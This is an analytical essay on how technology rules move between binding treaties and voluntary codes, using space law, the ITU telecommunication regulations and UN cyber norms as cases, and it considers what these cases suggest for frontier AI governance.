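# How technology rules move between binding law and voluntary codes, and what that predicts for frontier AI

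## What makes a rule binding, and how to tell when a regime has moved

Governments, companies and international bodies control technologies through written rules, only some of which are legally binding. A technology's regime is the whole set of rules, bodies and practices that govern it. Most regimes mix binding and non-binding rules, and the mix changes over time. States wrote the basic law of outer space into a treaty in 1967 and have since added mostly voluntary guidelines. Rules on trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides moved the other way, from voluntary rules in the 1980s to a treaty in 1998. The regime for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is still at an early stage. Companies have made public promises about safety, and governments have put some of them into law. The older regimes are evidence about where AI rules will go next, but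 only if "moving towards law" has a definite meaning.

### The kinds of rule

A rule is binding if breaking it has legal consequences. Between states, a binding rule is normally a treaty, a written agreement that international law obliges its members to keep. Inside a country, it may be a statute, which a legislature passes, or a regulation, which a government agency issues under powers that a statute gives it. It may also be a condition in a licence, the permission a regulator grants for an activity that the law otherwise forbids. A company that breaks a licence condition can lose the licence, even if no statute mentions what it did.

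A voluntary code is a written standard of conduct that states or companies adopt without a legal duty to obey it. Soft law is the lawyers' term for non-binding instruments in general, including guidelines, declarations and codes of conduct. Self-regulation is soft law that an industry or company writes for itself. People often treat soft law and self-regulation as the same thing, which is a mistake for AI in particular. *Soft law 2.0*, which summarises research at Arizona State University, reports 634 soft-law programmes on AI that had appeared by the end of 2019. Governments had started about a third of them. Governments acting alone had started just over half of the programmes in Europe and about a quarter of those in the United States.

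Whether a document is legally binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, not on its title. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) lists the usual signs of that intent: the language of obligation, formal ratification, and registration with the United Nations. The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, denied it legal force by specifying that it could not be registered with the UN. When states make a significant agreement without saying whether it is binding, lawyers presume that it is.

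### Obligation, precision and delegation

Judges treat a rule as either binding or not. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) point out in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that negotiators have more room, because they can weaken a treaty in several ways without saying that it is optional. Abbott and colleagues sorted these ways into three dimensions and called the combined result legalization.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. The strongest obligations are unconditional duties, such as the duty under diplomatic law to treat an embassy's archives as inviolable at any time and in any place. Escape clauses weaken an obligation. Most arms control treaties, for example, let a state withdraw if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Duties merely to "endeavor" to do something are weaker still, followed by recommendations and guidelines,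 and finally by texts that expressly deny having any legal force.

Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly". Vague rules are common in international law. For example, a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement required its members to "provide for high labor standards". Abbott and colleagues think many treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance with them.

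Delegation is the authority that parties give a third party, such as a court, an arbitrator or an international agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and sometimes write further rules. The scale runs from treaties that leave disputes to bargaining between their members, at the bottom, to bodies such as the European Court of Justice, near the top.

The dimensions vary independently, but the effect of one can depend on another. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade" with little detail about what that covers. It is still hard law because courts have spent more than a century deciding what the phrase means. Without courts, the same vagueness would make the rule softer, because the actors it is supposed to govern would interpret it themselves. Most international rules are in that position, so precision matters more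 between states than in domestic law.

A vague rule can change behavior where a precise one doesn't. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 mph and take "slowly" to mean ten less than usual. They will slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly" but not for a 55 mph limit. The vague sign works only because the drivers accept its spirit, and Abbott and colleagues expect people to interpret most vague rules in their own favor.

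The scheme deliberately leaves out how strict a rule is and whether anyone obeys it, so that researchers can ask separately whether legalization changes behaviour. Shaffer and Pollack borrow a related distinction from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala between compliance, which means that conduct matches the rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. For example, states can comply perfectly with a treaty that has no effect because it requires nothing new of them.

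### Scoring three space instruments

Three texts in space law show how the scales work. In 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of nine legal principles for activities in space. The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967. In 2007 the UN's space committee adopted guidelines on limiting debris, the dead satellites and rocket fragments that can wreck working spacecraft, and the General Assembly endorsed them. Abbott and colleagues did not score these texts, but their indicators make the texts fairly easy to place.

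| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Comparable example in Abbott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 declaration | Low: the General Assembly has no formal power to legislate | Low: general principles | Low: states consult one another | Group of 7 |
| 1967 Outer Space Treaty | High: binds its members, who may leave on a year's notice | Mostly low, with exceptions such as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | Low: no court or inspectorate | 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
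| 2007 debris guidelines | Low: the text declares itself not legally binding | Medium to high: names specific engineering practices, but few numbers | Low: each state applies them itself | Helsinki Final Act |

Between 1963 and 1967, essentially only the score for legal obligation changed. States carried much of the declaration's wording into the treaty, including the duty to act with "due regard" for the interests of other states, and made it legally binding. This is about as pure an example as one can find of hardening, the movement of a regime from voluntary codes towards binding rules.

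On preventing explosions in orbit, the 2007 guidelines give operators more specific instructions than the 1967 treaty does, and give critics a clearer basis for objecting, although they have no legal force. Suppose an operator retires a satellite with propellant still in its tanks, and the satellite later explodes. The treaty requires the responsible state to show due regard for others, but it has no definition that would settle whether the state did so and no body to decide. The guidelines call on operators to deplete or make safe every on-board source of stored energy once the mission no longer needs it. An engineer can follow that instruction, and an outsider with the operator's records can check whether the engineer did. If fragments hit someone else's satellite, though, the injured state couldn't base a legal claim on the guidelines and would have to argue from the treaty's rules on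 liability.

A regime softens when it moves from binding rules towards voluntary codes, and the space case also shows that this can happen without repealing anything. The 1967 treaty binds its members as firmly as before, but states put the newer rules into guidelines. Checking only whether the treaty is still in force would miss the change.

A regime can become much more demanding without crossing the line between voluntary and binding, so it is also a mistake to count only moves from code to treaty. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding convention written in general language. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise and elaborate rules, and its members later set up a procedure for dealing with states that failed to keep them. Obligation was high throughout, while precision rose sharply and delegation rose a little.

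Abbott and colleagues give the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision, but they warn against treating the resulting order as strict. Their order ranks a vague treaty above a precise guideline, and the satellite example suggests that this ranking can be backwards for the people who have to act on the rule.

Their scheme has also left the term soft law with two meanings. Many lawyers use it for anything non-binding. Shaffer and Pollack, following Abbott and his co-author Duncan Snidal, use it for any arrangement that is weak on at least one of the three dimensions, which makes the Outer Space Treaty partly soft. The lawyers' usage is simpler because a vague treaty still counts as binding.

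### Rules between states and rules on companies

Treaties bind states, but most of the conduct that matters in technology is by companies. A treaty usually applies to companies only when a state passes a law or attaches conditions to a licence. Every regime therefore has two levels, the rules between states and the rules each state imposes on companies, and one can become more binding while the other becomes less so.

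In 2011 the UN endorsed its nonbinding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which describe the checks companies should make for abuses connected with their operations. Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, recounts that many companies responded slowly and that reports of serious abuses in the supply chains of well-known brands caused revulsion. France passed a law in 2017 that made some of these checks compulsory for companies, and Germany adopted its own in June 2021. Negotiators at the UN had meanwhile held six rounds of talks on a treaty without concluding one. By 2021, then, the regime had hardened for companies in France and Germany but not between states.

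The space debris guidelines bind no state, but a national regulator can make similar requirements binding on an operator by writing them into its licence. Lawyers call it incorporation when a law, licence or funding condition gives legal effect to a code that somebody else wrote. In finance, for example, the World Bank's environmental policies bind a borrower once a loan agreement includes them.

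AI rules already differ in how binding they are. *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations* (Qiu and Cheng, 2026) describes the international rules as predominantly soft law. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, binds companies directly. Whether AI governance is hardening is therefore a separate question for the international rules and for EU law.

### Three expectations about movement

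Scholars of international law have offered three general accounts of how binding and voluntary rules relate over time, and they lead to different forecasts.

In the most familiar account, soft law is a step towards hard law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set this out carefully in a companion article to the legalization paper. Binding agreements are difficult for states. They bargain hard because they will have to live with the result, ratification at home may fail, and a treaty surrenders some control over sensitive matters. When the facts are uncertain, a state may not know which rule would suit it. A voluntary code reduces all these difficulties and gives the parties time to learn. Abbott and Snidal later described three routes to deeper cooperation: a general framework treaty that gains detail, an agreement among a few states that gains members, and a non-binding instrument that leads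 to binding commitments.

Abbott and Snidal wrote that soft law is "sometimes designed as a way station to harder legalization", but "often it is preferable on its own terms". Other writers make the stronger claim that soft law is by nature a stage in the making of hard law. A code that stayed voluntary for decades would count against only the stronger claim. Abbott and Snidal's view implies that codes should harden when uncertainty falls and the parties come to agree on what they want.

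*When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) gives a gloomier view of treaties. States deposited between 34 and 37 new multilateral treaties with the UN Secretary-General in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the 2000s. The paper's other counts also show a decline. For example, American presidents sent 210 treaties to the Senate in the 1990s and 136 in the following decade.

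Pauwelyn and colleagues give several reasons for the shift from treaties to informal arrangements. Treaties already exist on most major subjects, and replacing one is harder than writing the first. Governments have also come to prefer informal arrangements. Germany, for example, tells its ministries to check, before they negotiate a treaty, whether something short of a binding agreement would do. Much international business is now conducted between regulators, central banks and private bodies, many of which have no legal power to conclude a treaty. Technical rules also need constant revision, and treaties are poorly suited to that. They argue that in internet standards, medical devices and finance, the informal rules are strictly drafted and carry a higher expectation of compliance than many treaties.

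Their count of no new treaties from 2011 to 2013 is hard to reconcile with the Arms Trade Treaty of April 2013, which they cite as a breakthrough. States have since concluded the Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) and a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas (2023), so it is safer to say that treaty-making has slowed than that it has stopped. The argument also concerns only rules between states, so it doesn't rule out new national statutes.

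Shaffer and Pollack object that states and other actors can promote new codes or treaties to undermine existing rules. In their view, earlier writers overlooked this and treated codes and treaties as either alternatives or complements. States often disagree about which deal to make, because each would like to export its own standards and leave the adjusting to others. Much theory leaves out this conflict by treating cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone wants the same deal and the only worry is cheating. With many international bodies to choose from, a state that dislikes the rules in one can promote rules it prefers in another. Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

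Where powerful states agree, codes and treaties are likely to build on each other, much as Abbott and Snidal describe. Where they disagree, each side is likely to use whatever instruments it can get to counter the other's. States will choose binding rules for this when they are sure of their interests and have enough support, and otherwise they will settle for soft law. In these conflicts, talks over a code turn into hard bargaining once the code might affect a legal dispute elsewhere, and a treaty loses some of its certainty when a rival text contradicts it.

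Companies can also use voluntary codes to resist law, often before any law exists. Adopting a code to make legislation less likely is known as forestalling. Video game publishers, for example, created their rating system to keep the government out of their sector, according to *Soft law 2.0*. From the outside, forestalling can look exactly like a first step towards law.

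## Space law from treaties to guidelines

In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the UN General Assembly asked a committee of 18 states to consider how countries should cooperate in outer space. A year later it made the committee permanent, with 24 members. The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) went on to draft most of the international law specific to space, including a declaration in 1963 and then five treaties, the last of them in 1979.

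COPUOS adopts a text only if no member objects. This consensus rule suited its early years, when the United States and the Soviet Union did nearly all the launching and neither would have let a majority overrule it.

### Five treaties in twelve years

*A Brief Overview of Norms Development in Outer Space*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), attributes the declaration's quick conversion into a treaty to its very wide support among states. Four more treaties followed, each on a subject that the Outer Space Treaty covers only in general terms, and the later ones drew less support. In the table, the older counts come from UNIDIR and the newer ones from COPUOS's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025).

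| Treaty | Subject | Parties, early 2010s | Parties, 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | General principles | 102 | 116 |
| Rescue Agreement (1968) | Help for astronauts, return of spacecraft | 92 | 100 |
| Liability Convention (1972) | Compensation for damage | 89 | 100 |
| Registration Convention (1975) | National registers of space objects, reports to the UN | 60 | 76 |
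| Moon Agreement (1979) | The Moon and other celestial bodies, including their resources | 15 | 17 |

The Moon Agreement's age doesn't explain why it has so few parties. Older treaties have had longer to gain members, but the Registration Convention is only four years older and has more than four times as many.

The table also shows that states are still joining the older treaties. Malaysia ratified the Outer Space Treaty in October 2025, a month after joining the Registration Convention, according to its delegate in the April 2026 United Nations transcript *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

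Membership is a poor guide to how well a treaty works, though. Under the Liability Convention, a state whose satellite suffers damage in orbit has to prove that the other side was at fault. States have never agreed what a careful operator should do, so fault is close to impossible to prove. The Belfer Center, in *Governing Outer Space*, concludes that the convention does nothing in practice to discourage operators from creating debris. (The Belfer Center is a research centre at Harvard.)

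### How the Moon Agreement passed and then failed

After American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, the two-year-old Outer Space Treaty seemed abstract, and many developing countries feared that one or two rich states would take the Moon's valuable resources. In July 1970 Argentina proposed a treaty that would make lunar resources the "common heritage of mankind", meaning that they would belong to humanity as a whole, so nobody could claim them and everybody would have a stake in the proceeds.

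Fukushima and Akiyama (2026), in *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?*, reconstruct the talks from UN records. India and Iran included Argentina's idea in their own drafts. The Soviet Union opposed it, arguing among other things that Soviet civil law had no concept of "heritage" and that the word could only have a philosophical meaning. The United States accepted a form of shared ownership, but in different words.

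The two superpowers also disagreed with each other. The Americans wanted the treaty to cover all celestial bodies, while the Soviets wanted to deal with the Moon first. The Soviets also opposed a 1972 American proposal that states announce every mission sixty days ahead.

The final text combined several countries' positions. It covers the Moon and other celestial bodies, as the Americans had asked. States report on a mission only after launch, which was closer to the Soviet position. A Brazilian compromise kept the common heritage language. The parties must also set up an international regime to govern lunar resources once exploiting them becomes feasible. Nobody in 1979 knew what that regime would charge, permit or forbid, and Fukushima and Akiyama list this economic uncertainty among the reasons technologically advanced states did not join.

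Under the consensus rule, either superpower could have blocked the text, but neither did. Fukushima and Akiyama attribute this partly to the rule itself. Since any state could block agreement, all of them had to keep adjusting the wording until none objected. They also point to the committee's membership, which had doubled to about 50 by 1979. Many of the new members were recently independent countries that wanted a fairer share of the world economy.

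Their title uses the word "opposition", which is a little strong for states that let the treaty through. A simpler explanation is that a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that dislikes a text can let it pass, avoid the blame for a veto, and then stay out. Consensus in the committee therefore showed only that no state minded the treaty's existence enough to block it.

The agreement needed five ratifications to come into force and did not get them until 1984, according to the United Nations' official membership record, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. France and India signed in the early 1980s but never ratified it.

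Saudi Arabia, a party to the Moon Agreement since 2012, gave notice in January 2023 that it was leaving, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. No state had withdrawn from any of the five space treaties before. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* notes that Saudi Arabia gave notice less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for lunar exploration led by the United States. Some governments do not see the two as strictly incompatible. Austria, a party to the Moon Agreement since 1984, signed the Accords in 2024 and is still in the treaty.

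### Why no treaty followed

The consensus rule, often blamed for the long gap since 1979, can't be the whole explanation, because COPUOS adopted all five treaties under it. Consensus blocks agreement when members want different things, and after 1979 they did. Developing countries had the numbers to insist on sharing the benefits of space, but the spacefaring states had just shown that they would not join a treaty on those terms. A new treaty acceptable to both groups was hard to imagine, and one that satisfied only the developing countries would have ended up like the Moon Agreement, without the spacefaring states.

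Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, puts more weight on the committee's size. He was writing for the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit with observer status at COPUOS. The committee had 110 members by 2026. Martinez argues that each new member makes it more legitimate but also makes consensus, which he defines as "100 percent agreement", harder to reach, so members have to weaken whatever they do agree on. This is plausible for the last decade, but it fits the original halt in treaty-making less well, since the committee had only about 50 members when it adopted its last treaty and most of the growth came afterwards.

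His account of the June 2026 session also suggests that disputes between large states matter more than the committee's size. Earlier in the year the United States had rejected the term "developing countries" in committee documents and asked for "countries in special situations". China and several others refused to drop the old wording. The committee could not adopt its report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. Italy, as chair, had to try to negotiate one before the General Assembly discussed space in October. A UN funding shortage had also cut the session by a day.

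Treaty proposals unrelated to this dispute have done no better. Russia and China have both proposed agreements to prevent an arms race in space, and academics have suggested amending or replacing the Outer Space Treaty. The Belfer Center describes the result as an "all-or-nothing" exercise. One state wants limits on weapons, another a share of lunar resources, and a third safety zones around its equipment, and each can hold up the others' priorities until it gets its own.

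States still accept binding rules in space when they need them badly enough. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, allocates radio frequencies and coordinates satellite positions in some orbits. Its treaty had 194 parties at the start of 2025, far more than any of the five COPUOS treaties. Two satellites using the same frequency in the same place can ruin each other's signals, so every operator gains from having a rule, even if it would have preferred a different one. States have no such common interest in lunar resources, because a state that can reach them may do better without a rule.

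### Principles and guidelines

The first attempt to do without a treaty went badly. From the late 1960s, governments worried that foreign satellites would beam television and propaganda directly into their citizens' homes. A COPUOS working group spent years on the problem. It began close to agreement on the aims, then split between defenders of the free flow of information and defenders of sovereignty over whether a broadcaster would need the receiving state's prior consent. Consensus proved impossible, so in 1982 supporters took the draft principles to the General Assembly, which can decide by majority, and won a vote there. The vote did not persuade the broadcasting states, and according to UNIDIR, few states have complied with the principles.

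The committee went back to consensus for its 1986 principles on remote sensing, which means observing the Earth from satellites. States with such satellites again had different interests from states without them. This time the negotiators left out what they could not settle, including whether a country has any property right in images of its own natural resources. Under the modest principles that remained, states that observe others should consult them on request and give them access to the data on a non-discriminatory basis.

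These principles have had more lasting influence than their wording would suggest. UNIDIR reports that France, Japan, India, Thailand and the United States have incorporated them into laws or policies. Their language on natural disasters also led to a charter under which space agencies supply satellite data to countries hit by floods or earthquakes. But the principles have remained non-binding internationally for forty years, which counts against the claim that soft law is inherently a step toward treaties.

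Later texts followed the same pattern. After a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor crashed in Canada in 1978, COPUOS spent years writing principles on nuclear power in space. It narrowed them to exclude propulsion because some members feared they would hinder new technology. Debris guidelines came in 2007, and guidelines for the long-term sustainability of outer space activities in 2019. The 2019 guidelines cover matters such as sharing contact details between satellite operators and checking whether two objects are likely to collide (conjunction assessment).

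Evidence on how far states follow the 2019 guidelines is thin. Malaysia told the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026 that its new licensing system keeps national activities in line with them. Officials at several national space agencies told the Belfer Center's researchers that their agencies weigh the advantages and disadvantages of complying rather than treating it as a duty. A government's account of itself and a small set of interviews can't show how common compliance is. In the committee's own follow-up, an expert group was trying in June 2026 to turn the guidelines on contact details and collision checks into practical recommendations, but according to Martinez it could not reach consensus. Both guidelines deal with a danger that every satellite operator shares, so the difficulty isn't confined to topics where money is at stake.

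### The Artemis Accords

The United States has also looked for agreement outside the committee. In 2020 NASA and the State Department launched the legally non-binding Artemis Accords with seven other countries. The accords cover topics including emergency help, the release of scientific data, debris, the protection of historic sites and the use of space resources (AIP, *US Artemis Accords Hit 50 Signatories in 2024*, 2024).

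The Artemis Accords have grown quickly, from 50 signatories in late 2024 to 61 in April 2026. Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The Outer Space Treaty took decades to pass 100 parties, but this comparison makes the Accords look more successful than they are, because a minister can sign a political text quickly, while a treaty normally needs ratification at home.

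The Accords also illustrate the tactic Shaffer and Pollack describe, because two provisions rest on readings of the Outer Space Treaty that Russia or China could have blocked in COPUOS. The signatories agree to coordinate through "safety zones", areas around a lunar site where others should avoid causing interference. They also affirm that taking resources from the Moon does not in itself breach the treaty. Russia and China say that safety zones amount to claiming territory. Several developing countries object that the Accords endorse private mining without committing to share the benefits. China and Russia are planning their own lunar research station, which could lead to a rival framework.

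### Who may own what they mine

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation" by claims of sovereignty, by use or by any other means, but the treaty does not define appropriation. Supporters of mining usually compare the Moon to the high seas, which no state owns but where fishers own the fish they catch. Opponents compare it to the deep seabed, where no state may claim territory either, but an international authority controls mining on behalf of everyone. In April 2026, Greece recommended that authority to the Legal Subcommittee as a possible model.

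While the diplomats argued, some governments passed their own laws on space resources. A 2015 US law gives US citizens the right to own, transport, use and sell resources they recover from space, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. In 2020 NASA hired companies, including the Japanese firm ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary, to collect small amounts of lunar soil and sell them to the agency. A few legal scholars see these developments as the beginnings of customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires or permits it. The Belfer Center doubts this because too many states object.

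COPUOS formed a working group on space resources in 2022 and gave it five years. Its mandate includes possible "additional international governance instruments". After the group's expert meetings, Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) expressed optimism that a "grand bargain" between private investors and public interests was within reach. The group has been more cautious and is negotiating recommended principles. It circulated a first draft, COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, in March 2025.

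States have been marking up the draft ever since. COPUOS members have not yet agreed even on a passage in the draft preamble stating that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations. It remains in square brackets, which mark unsettled wording in UN drafts. In October 2025 *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), from Space Renaissance International, a COPUOS observer, commented on another unsettled passage, a possible addition to the principle on non-appropriation. The addition would state that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation, which the Accords also say in almost the same words.

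In April 2026 the group agreed to work through the draft in order, from the preamble to the definitions to the principles. According to a second United Nations transcript, the group's chair told the subcommittee that members would get a consolidated version by early September and hold up to six extra meetings from 24 September. The aim is consensus by 2027.

The American delegation told the same session that "We do not need further legally binding agreements" and offered to discuss non-binding principles and guidance instead. There is a reasonable case for that position. Governments can agree on non-binding texts when they can't agree on treaties, and they can copy those texts into national law, as several did with the 1986 principles. Mining companies also already have national statutes to work under. The opposite view is that guidelines leave every hard question to whoever is strongest.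 The Belfer Center comes close to this view when it calls the committee's voluntary commitments "unenforceable precisely where disagreements begin to emerge".

On resources, the critics are mostly right about who is deciding. American and Luxembourg law lets companies plan today to sell lunar material, and nothing COPUOS has agreed allows or prevents it. The American statute will stand whether or not the committee accepts the disputed addition, but acceptance would give the American reading the backing of a UN text. So far, moving early and having companies that want to mine have mattered more than a country's overall strength. Luxembourg is tiny, and Russia and China have failed to get their reading accepted.

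The critics' case is weaker when they blame this on guidelines. The 1979 Moon Agreement was a binding treaty on the same question, and the countries most likely to mine the Moon did not join it. The treaty left the decision with the same governments that guidelines do now. The guidelines also seem to have some force. Delegates have bargained hard over bracketed wording for two years because they expect lawyers to cite the text later as evidence of what the Outer Space Treaty means.

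### A regular conference of the parties

The Belfer Center proposes making binding rules without a new treaty by giving the Outer Space Treaty a conference of the parties, a regular meeting at which members review a treaty and adopt decisions on how to apply it. Many environmental treaties have one. The parties could agree on what "appropriation" means, and their definition would inform how everyone reads the treaty. Governments wouldn't have to ratify the definition, so in the United States it wouldn't need the Senate's consent. The Belfer Center adds that negotiators who meet every year get used to working with each other, and that public attention puts pressure on them to finish.

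COPUOS can't easily do this job itself, because its membership doesn't match that of the Outer Space Treaty. In early 2025, 18 of the committee's 104 members were not parties to the treaty, and 30 parties were not on the committee (Secure World Foundation, *Growth of Committee membership and universalisation of the five United Nations treaties*, 2025).

The proposal would probably achieve less than the Belfer Center claims. The Center says that such decisions would become binding law, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires only that later agreements between the parties be "taken into account" in interpreting a treaty. Lawyers generally understand that to mean agreement among all the parties, so one determined objector could still prevent it, and there would be several on resources. The United States has just said that it wants no more binding agreements, so it would have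 little reason to help create a body for making them. The proposal looks better suited to questions that divide states less, such as who must move when two satellites are on course to collide, although the expert group's failure in June 2026 suggests that agreement could be difficult even there.

The Secure World Foundation points to a more limited option that already exists. A third of the parties to the Registration Convention can request a conference to review it, and the conference goes ahead if a majority agrees. A majority can also amend the convention, so no single state could veto the conference or an amendment. But an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and the United States, Russia and China could decline to accept one, as they did with the Moon Agreement.

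## Internet rules between states after the 2012 treaty split

At a conference in Dubai in December 2012, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to vote signed a new version of the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on telephone and other communication services between countries. The United States, the members of the European Union and others objected and refused to sign. The old and new versions are now both in force, for different sets of states, and the internet depends mostly on rules found in neither.

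### What the 1988 regulations required

The ITU's members adopted the original regulations in Melbourne in 1988. In most countries at the time, a single telephone company, usually state-owned, handled every international call. A call from Nairobi to Paris needed two such companies to cooperate, and the regulations required governments to ensure that they did. Operators had to aim for a satisfactory quality of service and give priority to distress calls. A government that cut off international service had to notify the others through the ITU immediately.

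The most detailed provisions covered payments between phone companies. The caller's company collected the charge and paid the company at the other end a share of a per-minute rate the two had agreed on, called the accounting rate. If the rate was a dollar, split evenly, and a French company sent a Kenyan company ten million more minutes of calls than it received back, it owed the Kenyan company five million dollars. Countries that received more calls than they made, many of them poor, came to rely on this income.

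The regulations referred to the ITU's technical recommendations but specified that this did not make them binding. They also let operators make "special arrangements" outside the general rules.

In the 1990s many governments ended their telephone monopolies, and traffic began moving to the internet, where networks connect under private contracts that don't use the accounting rate. Two networks of similar size often swap traffic for free, while a small network pays a larger one to carry its traffic to the rest of the world.

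The internet's technical rules also came from outside the ITU. Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write the basic protocols. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) stresses that anyone can take part in the IETF and that adopting its standards is voluntary, though the society is the IETF's parent organisation and so not neutral. The standards work without legal force because a network that ignores them can't exchange traffic with the others. ICANN, a non-profit founded in California in 1998, coordinates domain names and uses contracts to bind the companies that run them to its rules.

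The internet therefore has many enforceable obligations, but most are between companies. Although no one repealed the treaty, the rules between states became less binding because traffic moved outside its scope.

ICANN had a serious political weakness because it did part of its work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce until 2016. Other governments could fairly complain that this gave the United States a special position.

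### The Dubai conference

Russia wanted the new treaty to give governments equal rights to manage the internet, including the allocation of its names and addresses. Late in the conference, a group that also included China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates circulated a joint proposal along these lines, then withdrew it. Europe's big telephone companies had proposed that senders of traffic pay the networks that deliver it. Some African and Arab governments liked that idea, which might have replaced part of the income they were losing from telephone calls.

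Neither proposal reached the final text. Negotiators added articles on network security and spam, which commit states only to "endeavour" to act. They also included a sentence excluding the content of communications from the treaty. In a separate, non-binding resolution, they called for all governments to have an equal role in international internet governance.

The new articles would score low on each of Abbott and colleagues' scales. American officials objected mainly to what the articles could lead to. A network operator may have to examine messages to decide which are spam, so a government could cite the spam article to justify censorship, even though the treaty excludes content. The Americans also didn't want to bring the internet into the ITU, where only governments vote and companies and technical organisations attend the main conferences as observers. These fears were reasonable given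 what Russia had proposed at the same conference.

The conference's procedure made agreement less likely. The ITU's secretary-general had promised to work by consensus, but the chair adopted the internet resolution late one night after asking delegations for a show of support. The next day Iran forced a vote on a sentence about states' right of access to international telecommunication services, and won 77 to 33. The United States soon announced it would not sign. India and Kenya did not sign either, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

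These governments lost little by refusing, because the 1988 text still applied to them. The 2012 version took effect in 2015 among the states that accepted it. Under the law of treaties, those states apply the 2012 text with each other and the 1988 text with states that did not accept the new version, such as Germany.

### Fourteen years of talks about a revision

The ITU has since convened three expert groups to review the regulations, and they met sixteen times between 2017 and January 2026. The ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) shows that the members could not even agree on whether having two versions is a problem.

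They also disagreed about whether anybody uses the regulations. European governments surveyed operators in their region and found none that did. Post-Soviet governments surveyed operators in theirs and found some that cite the regulations in commercial contracts. Both findings may well be true, since operators in the two regions may do business differently, but each survey supported the position of the governments that ran it.

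Members that want a revision listed many subjects for it, including cybersecurity, taxation, satellite constellations and AI. Opponents replied that a treaty is too inflexible for technologies that change this quickly. The expert group ended with four options: end the talks, pause them until there is consensus, set up another group, or call a new treaty conference.

The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, wants the conference. It argues in an annex to the ITU's report that parties who want a better treaty are entitled to write one, and that those who prefer the 1988 text can keep it. It also complains that some of the countries blocking a revision have been writing technology agreements among themselves that developing countries cannot join. That complaint has some merit, but the RCC's plan repeats the method used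 in Dubai and could easily produce a third version of the treaty.

The RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) left the decision to the ITU's four-yearly conference, which met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. African states were also pressing for changes, and Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa had filed a paper on revising the regulations in April, according to ITU records. Two days before the conference opened, an African group proposed amending the review process, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The Internet Society opposed a new treaty conference because it feared another split like the one in Dubai.

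Delegates in Doha could decide whether to continue the review or call a treaty conference, but they could not rewrite the regulations, so both versions remain in force. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU's closing announcement gives no details of how delegates resolved the dispute, and that only authorised ITU users can read the provisional texts. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed those texts, a much larger share than in Dubai, so there was probably no second open split.

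Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, argues that the United States has largely won and that the open fight over internet governance is fading. She managed the American side of the ICANN handover, and she gives much of the credit to the 2016 decision to let the government's contract expire. She is right that the network has stayed outside the treaty. Her side also did well in the UN General Assembly's 2025 review of internet policy, which reaffirmed that companies, engineers and civil society should share in governing the internet. The review also made permanent the Internet Governance Forum, which hosts discussions but makes no binding decisions. But the filings by the RCC and the African states in 2026 suggest that many governments still want a treaty.

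### Rules for states' own cyberattacks

Russia has sought international rules on information security at the UN since 1998. In 2011 it published a draft convention and, with China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, proposed a code of conduct to the General Assembly. The code was voluntary, but Western governments disliked its content. It called on states to curb information that incites extremism or undermines other countries' political stability, which could cover ordinary criticism of a government. The United States argued that existing international law, including the UN Charter's limits on the use of force, already applies online and that voluntary norms could supplement it.

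In 2015 a UN group of 20 government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. They should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. They should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state under attack. That December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

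That same month hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The attack shows that endorsing the norms did not stop a government from doing what they most clearly discourage, though one attack doesn't prove that the norms have no effect.

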